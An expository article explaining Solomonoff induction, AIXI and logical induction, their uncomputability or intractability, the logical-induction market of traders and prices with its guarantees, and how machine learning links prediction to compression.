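# Solomonoff induction, AIXI and logical induction as guides to machine learning

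## What are the three ideals, and what stops a machine from running them?

Solomonoff induction, AIXI and logical induction are mathematical definitions of ideal reasoning. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published the oldest, a general method for predicting how a sequence will continue. Around 2000 Marcus Hutter extended it into a theory of action by defining an ideal agent called AIXI. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) instead addresses how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet.

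Machine learning researchers keep returning to these definitions, partly because language models learn by predicting the next symbol from the ones before it, which is the task Solomonoff studied. Solomonoff induction and AIXI are provably uncomputable, so no computer can run them as defined, however fast it is. Logical induction is computable, but it requires too much computation to be practical.

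### Empirical and logical uncertainty

Imagine a small computer with its source code taped to the lid. The program reads a 0 or a 1 from an input wire, adds it to the $10^{100}$th decimal digit of π, and prints whether the sum is "even" or "odd". A coin toss in another room determines the input.

Someone who has read every line of the code still can't say what the screen will show, partly because they don't know how the coin fell. This is *empirical uncertainty*, or ignorance of a fact about the world that an observation could settle. They also don't know the digit, but the definition of π fixes it and the code spells out how to get it, so they lack only the computing time. Known methods need something like $10^{100}$ steps or more. A machine that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second would need $10^{82}$ seconds, and the universe is only about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old. Not knowing the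 digit is *logical uncertainty*, which is ignorance of a mathematical fact, or of the output of a known program, that more computation could settle. Looking at the coin removes all the empirical uncertainty here but leaves the probability of "even" at about 50%.

Garrabrant and colleagues use a machine of this kind to draw the distinction, and point out that ordinary probability theory allows for uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. Suppose the far digit is a 7. Then "the digit is a 7" is a mathematical truth, and every statement implies a mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Anyone who obeys them must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this problem by 1950.

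Obeying such laws is called *coherence*, which means that the probabilities of logically related claims fit together as the laws of probability require. The classic argument for coherence is that incoherent probabilities always leave their holder open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them at their own stated probabilities. This standard is unreasonably strict for mathematics, because a bookmaker who knows the far digit can run a Dutch book against everyone who doesn't. *Calibration* is a more modest property, which requires that a fraction *p* of the claims given probability *p* turn out true. A person can be calibrated without being coherent. Someone who gives 10% to each possible value of the far digit, and of a thousand other far digits, will very probably be well calibrated, but they are incoherent in the strict sense because for every digit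 one of the ten claims is a theorem and should have probability 1.

### Solomonoff induction as a weighted mixture

Solomonoff's theory deals with the empirical side. Bits arrive one at a time, and before each one a predictor assigns a probability to each possible value. The usual score is *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor assigned to the bit that arrived. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/8 gives 3 bits, and 1 gives 0. Developers train language models to minimise the same quantity, with fragments of words in place of bits. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the step-by-step probabilities, so a predictor's total loss on a sequence $x$ is $-\log_2$ of the probability it assigned to $x$.

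Solomonoff proposed a way for a predictor with no background knowledge to spread its probability. It relies on what is now called *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a fixed universal computer (a computer that can run any program). *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) illustrates this with toy programs in Python. A program for an endless string of zeros needs two short lines, a loop and a print command. A program for ten zeros followed by endless ones is longer because it also needs a counter. A million coin flips almost certainly have no program much shorter than one that quotes them in full. The lengths depend on the choice of universal computer, which has caused a long dispute.

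The *universal prior* weights programs by length, and each extra bit halves the weight. One way to see where the halving comes from is to feed the universal computer with coin flips instead of a written program. The chance that the flips happen to spell out a particular program of $\ell$ bits is $2^{-\ell}$. The prior probability of a string $x$ is then the chance that the computer's output begins with $x$:

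$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is the universal computer and the sum runs over minimal programs, so no program merely extends another. The probability that a 1 follows $x$ is $M(x1)/M(x)$. Neth notes that a string gains probability when a short program prints it, and also when many programs do. Some programs print $x$ and then never print anything more, so the probabilities of the two continuations can add up to less than 1. Rescaling fixes this but makes the result harder to approximate.

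Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, sets out an equivalent form that makes the method's main virtue easy to prove. Take any list of predictors $q_1, q_2, \ldots$ and give each a positive weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The *mixture* is their weighted average:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\, q_i(x)$$

The mixture predicts each bit with a weighted average of its predictors' predictions. After seeing the bit, it raises or lowers each predictor's weight according to the probability that predictor gave to the bit. Solomonoff induction is this mixture for a list of predictors that covers everything a program can generate, including the output of programs that stall.

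No term in the sum is negative, so the whole is at least as large as any one part: $\xi(x) \ge w_i\, q_i(x)$. Taking $-\log_2$ of both sides turns this into a statement about losses:

$$\text{loss of the mixture on } x \;\le\; \text{loss of } q_i \text{ on } x \;+\; \log_2 \frac{1}{w_i}$$

The mixture's total loss over a sequence is therefore at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits more than that of a predictor with weight $w$. This bound holds for every sequence, however long, with no assumption about where the data came from.

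A mixture of two predictors illustrates the bound. It gives weight 1/1024 to a predictor that is certain every bit will be a 1, and 1023/1024 to one that treats every bit as a fair coin flip. Since $1024 = 2^{10}$, the mixture can lose at most 10 bits more than the all-ones predictor. If the data are all ones, the all-ones predictor loses nothing. The mixture initially gives the next 1 a probability of 50.05%, which rises to 75% after ten ones and 99.95% after twenty. Its total loss is 9.0 bits after ten ones and 9.999 after twenty, and it approaches 10 without reaching it. The fair-coin predictor has lost 20 bits after twenty ones and continues to lose one bit per step.

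Under the universal prior, a predictor that takes $K$ bits to write down has a weight of about $2^{-K}$, so the bound is about $K$ bits. For a 1,000-byte predictor, that is about 8,000 bits, which is negligible over a trillion symbols but too large to guarantee anything over a hundred. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) defend Solomonoff's approach in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, but grant that these constants get large when the competitor is a specialised method that draws on background information.

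If we assume that some computable probability rule generates the data, the mixture's predictions also converge on the true probabilities, except on a set of sequences with probability zero. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends this assumption on the ground that every physical system known so far is computable. Sterkenburg finds the claim hard to evaluate and quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked that, as far as he knows, nature does not share statisticians' computing limits. The loss bound does not need the assumption, because it only compares predictors with one another.

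### Why no program can compute it

To calculate $M(x)$, one would have to find every program whose output begins with $x$. Many programs are easy to classify because they soon print either $x$ or something else. But some run for a billion steps without printing anything, and no general method can tell which of these will eventually print $x$ and which will run forever without printing. This is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, one could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop, and then does the opposite.

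The best one can do is run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding to the sum as outputs come in. The estimate of $M(x)$ rises towards the true value, but nobody can tell how far it still has to go. Estimates of Kolmogorov complexity fall instead, as a search finds shorter and shorter programs, but the search never shows that the latest is the shortest. The prediction is harder to approximate because it is a ratio of two sums like $M(x)$, and the ratio may rise or fall as both sums grow. Sterkenburg proves that no computation can even approach it steadily from below. The estimates still converge to the right probability, which makes the prediction "limit-computable", but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one.

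Might some cleverer universal predictor avoid all this? An argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963, against Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of induction, closes the door. Take any computable predictor and build a sequence to defeat it, bit by bit:

1. Run the predictor on the sequence so far and read off its probability that the next bit is a 1.
2. If that probability is at least 1/2, make the next bit a 0. Otherwise make it a 1.
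3. Repeat with the longer sequence.

The predictor never assigns the actual next bit a probability above 1/2, so it loses at least one bit at every step. Yet the sequence is computable, since the recipe above is a program. Another predictor that follows the recipe gets every bit right and loses nothing. After a million steps the gap is at least a million bits, and it keeps growing, so no constant can bound it.

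In the simplest instance, which Neth gives, the predictor always assigns 50–50 odds and the recipe produces 0, 0, 0 and so on forever, about the easiest pattern to predict. Adding the rival to the mixture doesn't solve the problem, because if the enlarged mixture is computable, it has a rival of its own. The rival predicts better on one sequence, though not in general, and it needs somewhat more computing time because it has to run the original predictor to contradict its predictions. That one sequence is still enough to show that no computable predictor can keep within a fixed number of bits of every computable competitor.

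A machine can run an approximation, for instance one that allows only programs up to some length and stops each one after a fixed number of steps. But the approximation loses the property that made the ideal attractive, because it is a computable predictor and Putnam's recipe applies to it. Neth adds that two exact Solomonoff predictors built on different universal computers almost surely come to agree as data accumulate, but two computable approximations are not guaranteed ever to agree, because they can miss different patterns.

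An approximation can also predict well on average but fail badly in environments with low weight. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies predictors whose expected total log loss, averaged over all the environments in the mixture, exceeds the ideal by at most η bits. In an environment of weight $w$, the ideal mixture's total squared error is of order $\log(1/w)$. The paper's bound for the approximation adds a term of order $\eta/w$, and the paper shows that some approximations to the universal mixture do that badly. With $w = 1/1024$ and one bit of excess loss, the total squared error can rise from order 10 to order 1,000. Averaged over environments by weight, the added error is only of order η.

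$M(x)$ is *uncomputable*, meaning that no program can calculate it, even with unlimited time and memory. The far digit of π is only *intractable*, because a program could calculate it in principle but would need more time or memory than any real machine has. Faster hardware can make some intractable problems tractable, but it can't make an uncomputable one computable.

### AIXI and logical induction

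AIXI puts Solomonoff's mixture inside an agent. In each cycle the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defined AIXI as the agent that picks the actions with the highest expected reward when a universal prior over environments supplies the probabilities. AIXI is uncomputable because its prior is, and choosing actions makes it harder still to compute. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that exact AIXI is not even limit-computable. One reason is that when two actions have exactly the same expected reward, no such computation can establish the tie, even though either action would do. An agent that only has to come within a small margin of the best expected reward is limit-computable, provided the definition of future reward is also slightly changed. Leike and Hutter regard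 limit-computability as the minimum for any ideal agent, and say that a model without it would be "useless to guide practical research". Hutter had already constructed a computable version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of at most *l* bits and *t* steps per cycle. Its computation time per cycle is of order $t \cdot 2^l$. For $l = 1000$, or 125 bytes of code, $2^l$ is about $10^{301}$, which makes AIXI*tl* intractable.

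Logical induction starts from a reasoner with limited computing time. Each day a slow theorem prover releases more proved statements, and the reasoner must assign probabilities to mathematical sentences, most of them still undecided. Garrabrant and colleagues treat a probability as a price. If a sentence has a probability of 30%, anyone may buy or sell for 30 cents a ticket that pays one dollar if the sentence is true. A logical inductor is a sequence of such price lists from which no efficient betting strategy can earn unlimited profit at limited risk. This is weaker than a ban on all Dutch books, because it protects only against bookmakers with limited computing time. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets this condition, so logical inductors are computable, but they called the result "ultimately impractical" because the algorithm wastes resources and its guarantees hold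 only in the long run. Some uncomputability also remains, because no program can work out, for every provable sentence, how long its price will take to settle within a chosen distance of one dollar. Such a program could be used to decide which sentences are provable, and no program can do that, just as none can decide which programs halt.

Of the three, only logical induction can express doubt about a far digit of π. If we feed Solomonoff's mixture the digits of π in order, it is at first uncertain, but only about which program is producing them. Its total loss on the digits can't exceed roughly the length of a short program for π. From some point on, it therefore predicts nearly every digit with near certainty, no matter how long the digit would take to compute, because the mixture is defined as if every program's output were already known. AIXI makes the same assumption, which Garrabrant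 and colleagues call logical omniscience.

| Ideal | What it predicts or chooses | Computing time assumed | Uncomputable or intractable | Can it represent logical uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff induction | The probability of each possible next symbol in a sequence | Unlimited, and every program's output counts as known | Uncomputable, though an endless computation reaches the right values in the limit | No |
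| AIXI | The action with the highest expected reward | Unlimited, and every program's output counts as known | Uncomputable; only a near-optimal version is reachable in the limit | No |
| Logical induction | A probability for each mathematical sentence, revised daily | Finite each day, growing without end | Intractable | Yes |

### Three roles for an ideal that nobody can run

Engineers are used to ideals that can't be built. No real engine follows Sadi Carnot's cycle, but the cycle sets the highest efficiency that any heat engine can reach. The three ideals could be useful in different roles in machine learning, and an argument for using them in one role gives little support for using them in another.

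An ideal can be a source of algorithms. Someone simplifies the definition until a computer can run it, then judges the program by whether it works. How much of the original guarantee still holds matters little for this purpose.

An ideal can also be a standard for judging real systems. Solomonoff proposed this in 1997, when he called his theory "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". To be useful in this way, the standard should help us decide which of two real systems is better. Sterkenburg doubts that it can, because no computable approximation has the universal guarantee, so the guarantee can't be used to rank them. In his view, the remaining advice is roughly to include as many hypotheses as possible.

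The most ambitious role for the ideal is to explain why trained networks succeed, on the claim that they approximate it. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction (2025)* makes the claim in its title. Ebtekar and colleagues more cautiously write of evidence that the most advanced AI systems "roughly approximate" Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg objects that "approximate" explains nothing until it is defined precisely. For any computable predictor, even one that always gives 50–50 odds, one can choose a universal computer and a set of cut-offs under which it counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. To explain anything, a theorist would have to fix the computer and the cut-offs in advance and derive a prediction that could fail, such as how much data a network needs before it learns a pattern whose shortest program has a given length.

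## How does logical induction give probabilities to unproved mathematics?

Mathematicians often find a conjecture likely long before anyone proves it, and they revise that judgment as evidence comes in. When Yitang Zhang published a bound on the gaps between primes in 2014, Garrabrant and colleagues felt tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Ordinary probability theory gives no way to calculate how far to raise it, because it requires certainty about every theorem from the start. Logical induction is one of several attempts to assign probabilities without that requirement.

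### Earlier attempts

I. J. Good proposed a weaker kind of coherence for reasoners with limited time, and the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed another in 1967. Under proposals like Hacking's, B need not be at least as probable as A until someone has proved that A implies B. People are therefore not at fault for not having found the proof, but these proposals don't specify what probabilities people should hold while they only suspect that A and B are connected.

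In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman described the beliefs of a reasoner with unlimited time. This reasoner spreads weight over all the consistent ways of labelling every mathematical sentence true or false. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the labellings that make it true. Gaifman also wanted the reasoner to generalise from examples, so that its probability for a true claim about all numbers approaches 1 as it checks more cases. In 2013 Hutter and three co-authors defined sentence probabilities with this property, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no program can approximate them.

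MIRI's *New report* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Garrabrant's team also worked, gives the abstract of Sawin and Demski's proof about two kinds of mathematical claim. A single counterexample would refute a claim like Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The twin prime conjecture says that beyond every number there is another pair of primes that differ by 2, and no finite search could refute it because the next pair might lie beyond the numbers searched. Suppose a computable reasoner's probabilities tend to 1 on every true claim of Goldbach's kind and meet some mild coherence conditions. Sawin and Demski proved that the reasoner must then give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true claims of the twin-prime kind.

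A sentence about the reasoner itself shows how this can happen. Let S be the sentence "on infinitely many days, the reasoner gives S a probability below 1%". Logicians have a standard way of writing such self-referential sentences. If S is false, then from some day on its probability stays at 1% or more. This claim is of Goldbach's kind, since one later day with a lower probability would refute it, and it is true, so its probability tends to 1. But it implies that S is false, so the probability of S must tend to 0, which contradicts its staying at 1% or more. S is therefore true, yet its limiting probability is at most 1%. The same argument works for any smaller positive threshold.

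A computable method therefore has to give something up, and Garrabrant and colleagues gave up Gaifman's requirement of generalisation. A logical inductor never approaches certainty about a universal claim that has no proof, however many cases it has checked.

*All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that a reasoner who starts with probabilities for all sentences and updates them by Bayes' rule on each new theorem can be manipulated by someone who chooses which proofs to show. Suppose the reasoner gives 50% to A and 50%, independently, to each of many other claims. A proof that A implies the first of them rules out the case where A is true and the other claim is false, so the probability of A falls to 1/3. A second such proof lowers it to 1/5, and after ten it is 1/1025. Someone can use correct proofs like these to push the probability of A as low as they like, or raise it with proofs that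 other claims imply A. The post's real-life example is the axiom of choice, which people may doubt more after learning that it implies the Banach–Tarski paradox (that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the same size). *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes Sam Eisenstat's solution, a simple prior with its own Bayesian update that resists this manipulation and still converges to coherent probabilities. Logical induction does not update by Bayes' rule.

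### Prices, traders and exploitation

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a market with three components. The first is a slow theorem prover. On day *n*, its list of proved sentences might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most *n* characters. The second is a daily price list, in which a sentence's probability is the price of a share that pays a dollar if the sentence is true.

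The third component is the *traders*, programs that each produce a set of orders every day, such as "buy three shares of this sentence and sell two of that one". The size of each order may depend on today's prices and all earlier ones, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price produces only a tiny change in the order. A trader counts as efficient if its computing time for day *n* is at most some polynomial in *n*, such as $n^2$ or $5n^3$. On day 1,000, a limit of $n^2$ steps allows a million steps, while a trader that needed $2^n$ steps would need about $10^{301}$. The choice of polynomial limits is partly for convenience. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter limit on the traders would yield "dumber" inductors that run faster.

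To decide whether a trader is beating the market, we need to value its shares in unsettled sentences. On each day, we calculate the value of the trader's total holdings, including cash, in every plausible world. A plausible world is a way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the theorems released so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The trader *exploits* the market if these values, over all days and all plausible worlds, never fall below some fixed floor but have no ceiling. The **logical induction criterion** is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a *logical inductor* is any computable sequence of price lists that meets it.

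Take a program that nobody has finished running. Let A be the claim that its output is 3 and B the claim that its output is 5, and suppose the market prices A at 70 cents and B at 60. A trader sells one share of each and takes in $1.30. At most one claim can be true, so the trader owes at most a dollar and gains at least 30 cents. If the output is neither 3 nor 5, the trader keeps the whole $1.30.

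The theorem prover may take some time to prove that a program can't have two outputs. Until it does, a world in which A and B are both true is still plausible. In that world the trader owes two dollars on the pair, a net loss of 70 cents, so a careful trader will limit how much it sells. Once the theorem is proved, the trader can't lose money on the pair in any plausible world. If the prices never moved, it could sell another pair every day and be at least $30 ahead after a hundred days and $300 after a thousand. A market with these fixed prices is therefore not a logical inductor.

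The trader can profit by detecting that two prices are inconsistent, without predicting what the program will print. Every predictor in Solomonoff's mixture has to forecast each bit of the sequence, but a trader can specialise in one kind of inconsistency, such as a difference between the price of a sentence and the price of its double negation. It can even profit from sentences that can't be proved or refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of two such sentences where the axioms prove that at least one is true. A trader buys ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents, for five dollars in all. Once the prover outputs the theorem that at least one is true, the shares are worth at least ten dollars in every plausible world.

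### How the algorithm sets its prices

A computable market has to resist infinitely many efficient traders, so Garrabrant and colleagues first make a list that includes all of them. No program can determine in general which other programs run in polynomial time, so the list pairs every program with every polynomial. Each day, the program in each pair runs for at most the number of steps its polynomial allows for that day. If it hasn't produced a valid set of orders by then, it trades nothing, so every trader on the list is efficient.

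A trader may also run up debts without limit, for instance by making each new purchase ten times larger than the last. The algorithm therefore gives each trader a budget, and scales down its orders so that it can't lose more than the budget in any plausible world. Nobody knows in advance how large a budget a successful strategy needs, so the algorithm includes a copy of each trader for every budget of a whole number of dollars. It then pools all the copies into a single large trader. If $B^{k,b}_n$ stands for the day-*n* orders of the *k*-th trader on the list with a budget of *b* dollars, the pool's orders are

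$$F_n = \sum_{k}\sum_{b} 2^{-k-b}\, B^{k,b}_n$$

with the *k*-th trader joining on day *k*. The weights fall by half at each step, much as in the universal prior. They keep the pool's losses below $\sum_{k,b} b\,2^{-k-b} = 2$ dollars however badly its members do. If one member makes unlimited profit, its fixed fraction of the pool is unlimited too, and the other members can cost the pool at most two dollars. The pool therefore exploits any market that any efficient trader exploits, and the market has only one opponent to worry about.

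The remaining step is to choose prices at which the pool can't gain. We can adjust a price list by adding to each price the number of shares the pool would buy at that list, or subtracting the number it would sell, then raising any result below $0 to $0 and lowering any result above $1 to $1. The orders depend continuously on the prices, so the adjustment does too. Brouwer's theorem then guarantees a *fixed point*, a price list that the adjustment leaves unchanged. At such a list the pool can be a net buyer of a sentence only at $1 and a net seller only at $0, so neither trade can make money in any world.

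A smaller market with three traders shows how this works for the two claims about the program. The price of A is *p* and the price of B is *q*.

- One trader thinks A is worth 70 cents and buys $0.70 - p$ shares of it.
- Another thinks B is worth 60 cents and buys $0.60 - q$ shares of it.
- An arbitrageur sells $p + q - 1$ shares of each claim whenever the two prices add up to more than a dollar.

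Purchases and sales balance when $0.70 - p = 0.60 - q = p + q - 1$, which gives $p = 0.60$ and $q = 0.50$. The arbitrageur sells a tenth of a share of each for a total of 11 cents and owes at most 10 cents, so it gains at least a cent a day from the buyers. The buyer of A spends 6 cents a day and loses all of it in any world where A is false. Its one-dollar budget runs out on day 17. After that, nobody buys A shares from the arbitrageur, so purchases and sales can balance only when the two prices total a dollar or less and the arbitrageur stops selling.

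The fixed point may involve irrational prices, so the algorithm searches for rational prices close enough to the fixed point that the pool gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day *n* in any world. These gains add up to at most $\frac12 + \frac14 + \frac18 + \dots = 1$ dollar over all time. The pool therefore can't exploit the market, which means that no efficient trader can.

Continuity matters most for sentences about the market itself, such as "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". A trader that bought this sentence at any price below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or more would leave no price at which the market balances. A continuous trader has to shift gradually from buying to selling, so at some price in between it does neither. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that when the market prices a new sentence of this kind each day, the prices approach 50 cents so closely that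 no efficient trader can tell which side they will fall on.

### What the prices are guaranteed to do

Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that they or earlier writers wanted in a good reasoner under logical uncertainty. Their criterion includes two of them, computability and resistance to efficient exploitation, and they proved that ten more follow from it. They take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of good mathematical reasoning, much as supporters of ordinary probability theory point to how much follows from avoiding Dutch books. The theorems apply to every logical inductor and assume that the axioms are consistent.

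The price of every sentence converges. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever without ever holding more than one share. The limiting prices are also coherent. Theorems go to 1, sentences that the axioms refute go to 0, and if two sentences are incompatible, the price of "one or the other is true" is the sum of their prices. A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute ends up strictly between 0 and 1. If its price fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share for 50 cents, another for 25, another for 12.5 and so on, collecting unlimited shares for a dollar in total. Their possible value would have no upper limit, because the sentence remains true in some world consistent with the axioms.

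Coherence in the limit is fairly easy to get. A reasoner could eventually be right about everything provable by giving every sentence probability 0 and changing it to 1 once a proof appears. Demski had already published an algorithm in 2012 that was fully coherent in the limit, including for undecidable sentences. Logical induction adds the promise of good probabilities before the proofs arrive.

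**Early learning of patterns.** If an efficient program lists infinitely many theorems, the probability that the market gives the *n*-th theorem on day *n* tends to 1, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no proof covers all its inputs at once. The only way to prove the claim for a given input is to run the program. If this takes $2^n$ days for input *n*, the prover won't confirm the claim for input 100 for about $10^{30}$ days. But for all large enough *n*, the market gives the claim for input *n* a probability close to 1 by day *n*. They compare this to G. H. Hardy's growing trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced true formulas without proofs.

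The proof uses a trader that buys a share whenever the price of the latest case is below 95 cents, waits for the prover to confirm it, collects at least 5 cents in profit and starts again. The waits may keep getting longer, but the definition only requires that the trader's profit eventually grow without limit, and it sets no deadline. If the market underpriced such cases forever, this trader would exploit it. Because there is no deadline, the theorem gives no limit on how long the learning takes.

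The market learns relations between sentences in the same way. If each day brings seven new claims of which exactly three are provably true, their prices eventually add up to about 3, even when nothing indicates which three are true. For the program that outputs 0, 1 or 2, when *n* is large, the prices of the three possible outputs for input *n* add up to about 1 by day *n*.

A similar result covers programs that never stop. For any efficiently generated list of such programs and any computable time limit, the probability on day *n* that the *n*-th program stops within the limit tends to 0, even when the axioms can't prove that the programs run forever. If the axioms can't settle whether a program ever stops, the probability that it eventually stops does not tend to 0. Similarly, a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic gives a probability tending to 1 that proofs up to any computable length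 contain no contradiction, but its probability that the axioms are consistent does not tend to 1. Sawin and Demski's theorem had shown that this failure to generalise was unavoidable.

**Pseudorandom frequencies.** Some sequences of claims have no pattern that a trader could find. Claims that far-off digits of π are 7s are an example, if nobody can predict those digits efficiently. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence *pseudorandom* with frequency *p* if a fraction *p* of its claims is true under every selection or weighting that an efficient program can compute from the day and the prices, as long as the weights add up to infinity. If an efficient program generates the claims and the axioms settle each of them, then the price of the *n*-th claim on day *n* tends to *p*. If the market kept pricing such claims at 5 cents when 10% of them are true, a trader could buy shares at 5 cents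 that pay 10 cents on average. The theorem doesn't establish that any particular sequence is pseudorandom, so this has to be assumed for the digits of π.

**Calibration.** Suppose an efficient program lists claims that the axioms settle, one for each day, and the market prices infinitely many of them at about 80% on their day. If the fraction of those claims that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. One of the paper's examples shows why the condition is needed. The first claim depends on whether some far digit of π is even, the next 10 all depend on another far digit, the next 100 on a third, and so on, with each group ten times larger than the last. Someone who can't predict the digits should give each claim 50%. If the group of 1,000 turns out true, at least 90% of the claims so far are true. If the next 10,000 are then false, at most 10% are. The reasoner looks badly calibrated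 almost all the time, although each probability was sensible. When the fraction doesn't converge, Garrabrant and colleagues can guarantee good calibration only on infinitely many days, or on selected claims that are far enough apart for an efficient program to learn each result before the next prediction is due.

A reasoner can also easily fake calibration. If too few of the claims it assigns 80% turn out true, it can assign 80% to some that it knows are true. The paper therefore proves a stronger result. Where the fraction of true claims converges, no efficient way of selecting claims, even one based on the prices themselves, picks out claims whose prices stay too high or too low on average.

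**Trust in future beliefs.** If the axioms can describe computer programs, the market can price claims about its own later prices. The price of the *n*-th claim on day *n* then comes to match the market's expectation of that claim's price on a chosen later day. A logical inductor that has learned this pattern raises its estimate today if it expects to raise it tomorrow. Roughly, the claim's probability, given that its later price will be above 95 cents, is at least 95%, even if its present price is low. The result uses a slightly blurred threshold because of self-referential sentences. If a sentence is true exactly when its later price is below 50 cents, then learning that the later price will be 50 cents or more shows that the sentence is false, and a good reasoner should disbelieve it despite its later price.

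**Dominance over the universal prior.** Logical inductors can handle empirical uncertainty as well. Add symbols $b_1, b_2, \ldots$ that the axioms don't mention, and let them stand for the bits of some observed sequence. If $P_\infty(x)$ is the limiting price of the claim that the sequence begins with the string $x$, there is a constant $C > 0$ such that for every $x$

$$P_\infty(x) \ge C \cdot M(x)$$

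where $M$ is the universal prior. Taking logarithms, the limiting prices lose at most $\log_2(1/C)$ bits more than Solomonoff's mixture on any sequence. The reverse doesn't hold. The limiting prices give positive probability to the sequences that extend Peano arithmetic to a complete and consistent set of answers, and the universal prior gives them none.

This is consistent with Putnam's argument that no computable predictor can keep up with all the others, because the limiting prices, which the market would reach only after infinitely many days, are not computable. The prices on any given day are computable, so Putnam's argument still applies to a forecaster who uses the day-*n* prices to predict the *n*-th bit.

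### Running cost and speed of learning

All these results concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days. Their example is a market that sets every price to 0 on the 23rd day. The same holds for a market that sets every price to 0 for its first billion days, because traders can gain only a limited amount in that time. A finite record of prices therefore can't show whether a system satisfies the criterion. This is an obstacle to using the criterion to compare two real systems, and Sterkenburg found the same obstacle with Solomonoff's guarantee.

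Results about speed could close part of this gap, but "Logical Induction" has few. It says that its definitions are meant to make the theory clear rather than the algorithm fast. It gives no running time, because that depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the fractions it tries as prices. It describes a likely trade-off between the time spent per day and the number of days before prices settle, but leaves this as an open problem. Its one firm result about speed is that no program can work out how long each theorem's price will take to settle.

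Setting prices takes a great deal of computation. To test a single candidate price list, the algorithm as written calculates the pool's gain under every way of labelling the sentences in the pool's orders true or false. For 100 sentences there are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, labellings. A machine that checked $10^{18}$ a second would need about 40,000 years, and the algorithm may have to test a great many lists before one passes. It then repeats this for the next day, with more traders in the pool.

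A user also cannot direct the algorithm to concentrate on a particular sentence, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and the algorithm cannot judge which other sentences would be worth settling first. It finds patterns by brute force, running through every possible trader. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede that the way it changes its probabilities is "not very transparent", so even a correct probability would come without a readable reason.

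"Logical Induction" (2016) accepts most of this. It compares logical induction with Solomonoff induction rather than with working inference algorithms, and expresses the hope that logical induction will be useful in the way it says Solomonoff's theory has been. According to the paper, that theory supplied a general recipe that practical methods for combining models also follow: consult many experts, reward accurate predictions and penalise complexity. The paper's counterpart for mathematics is to show every expert the combined forecast and reward those that find inconsistencies in it. It suggests trying this with a small set of very fast traders in a narrow domain, using gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks) to find approximately stable prices. It says that experiments were still needed to find out whether such a system would learn to respect logical patterns.

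## What has machine learning theory taken from Solomonoff induction?

Researchers use Solomonoff's theory to interpret language models as data compressors, to design training objectives, to prove limits on a model's errors, and to argue that general-purpose learning is possible. Some of these methods grew out of the theory, but researchers attached Solomonoff's name to others that already existed.

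### Prediction as compression

A model that predicts a text well can also compress it. Claude Shannon established the link in 1948, sixteen years before Solomonoff's paper. *Arithmetic coding*, which Richard Pasco and Jorma Rissanen developed in the 1970s, puts it into practice. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a model that gives the letters A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 at every step, and Alice wants to send Bob the message "BA".

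1. Alice divides the numbers from 0 to 1 among the letters in proportion to their probabilities. A gets 0 to 0.5, B gets 0.5 to 0.75, and C gets the rest.
2. The message starts with B, so she keeps 0.5 to 0.75 and divides it in the same proportions. A's share is now 0.5 to 0.625.
3. The next letter is A, so she keeps 0.5 to 0.625 and sends the binary digits 100, because every number that begins 0.100 in binary lies in that range. Bob makes the same divisions and reads off B, then A.

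The final range has a width of 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, which is the probability the model gave to the message, and Alice needed $-\log_2(1/8) = 3$ bits. Most ranges don't line up with binary fractions like this, but with exact arithmetic the code is always less than 2 bits longer than the model's total log loss on the message. Training a language model to minimise log loss therefore also minimises the size of the compressed files it would produce.

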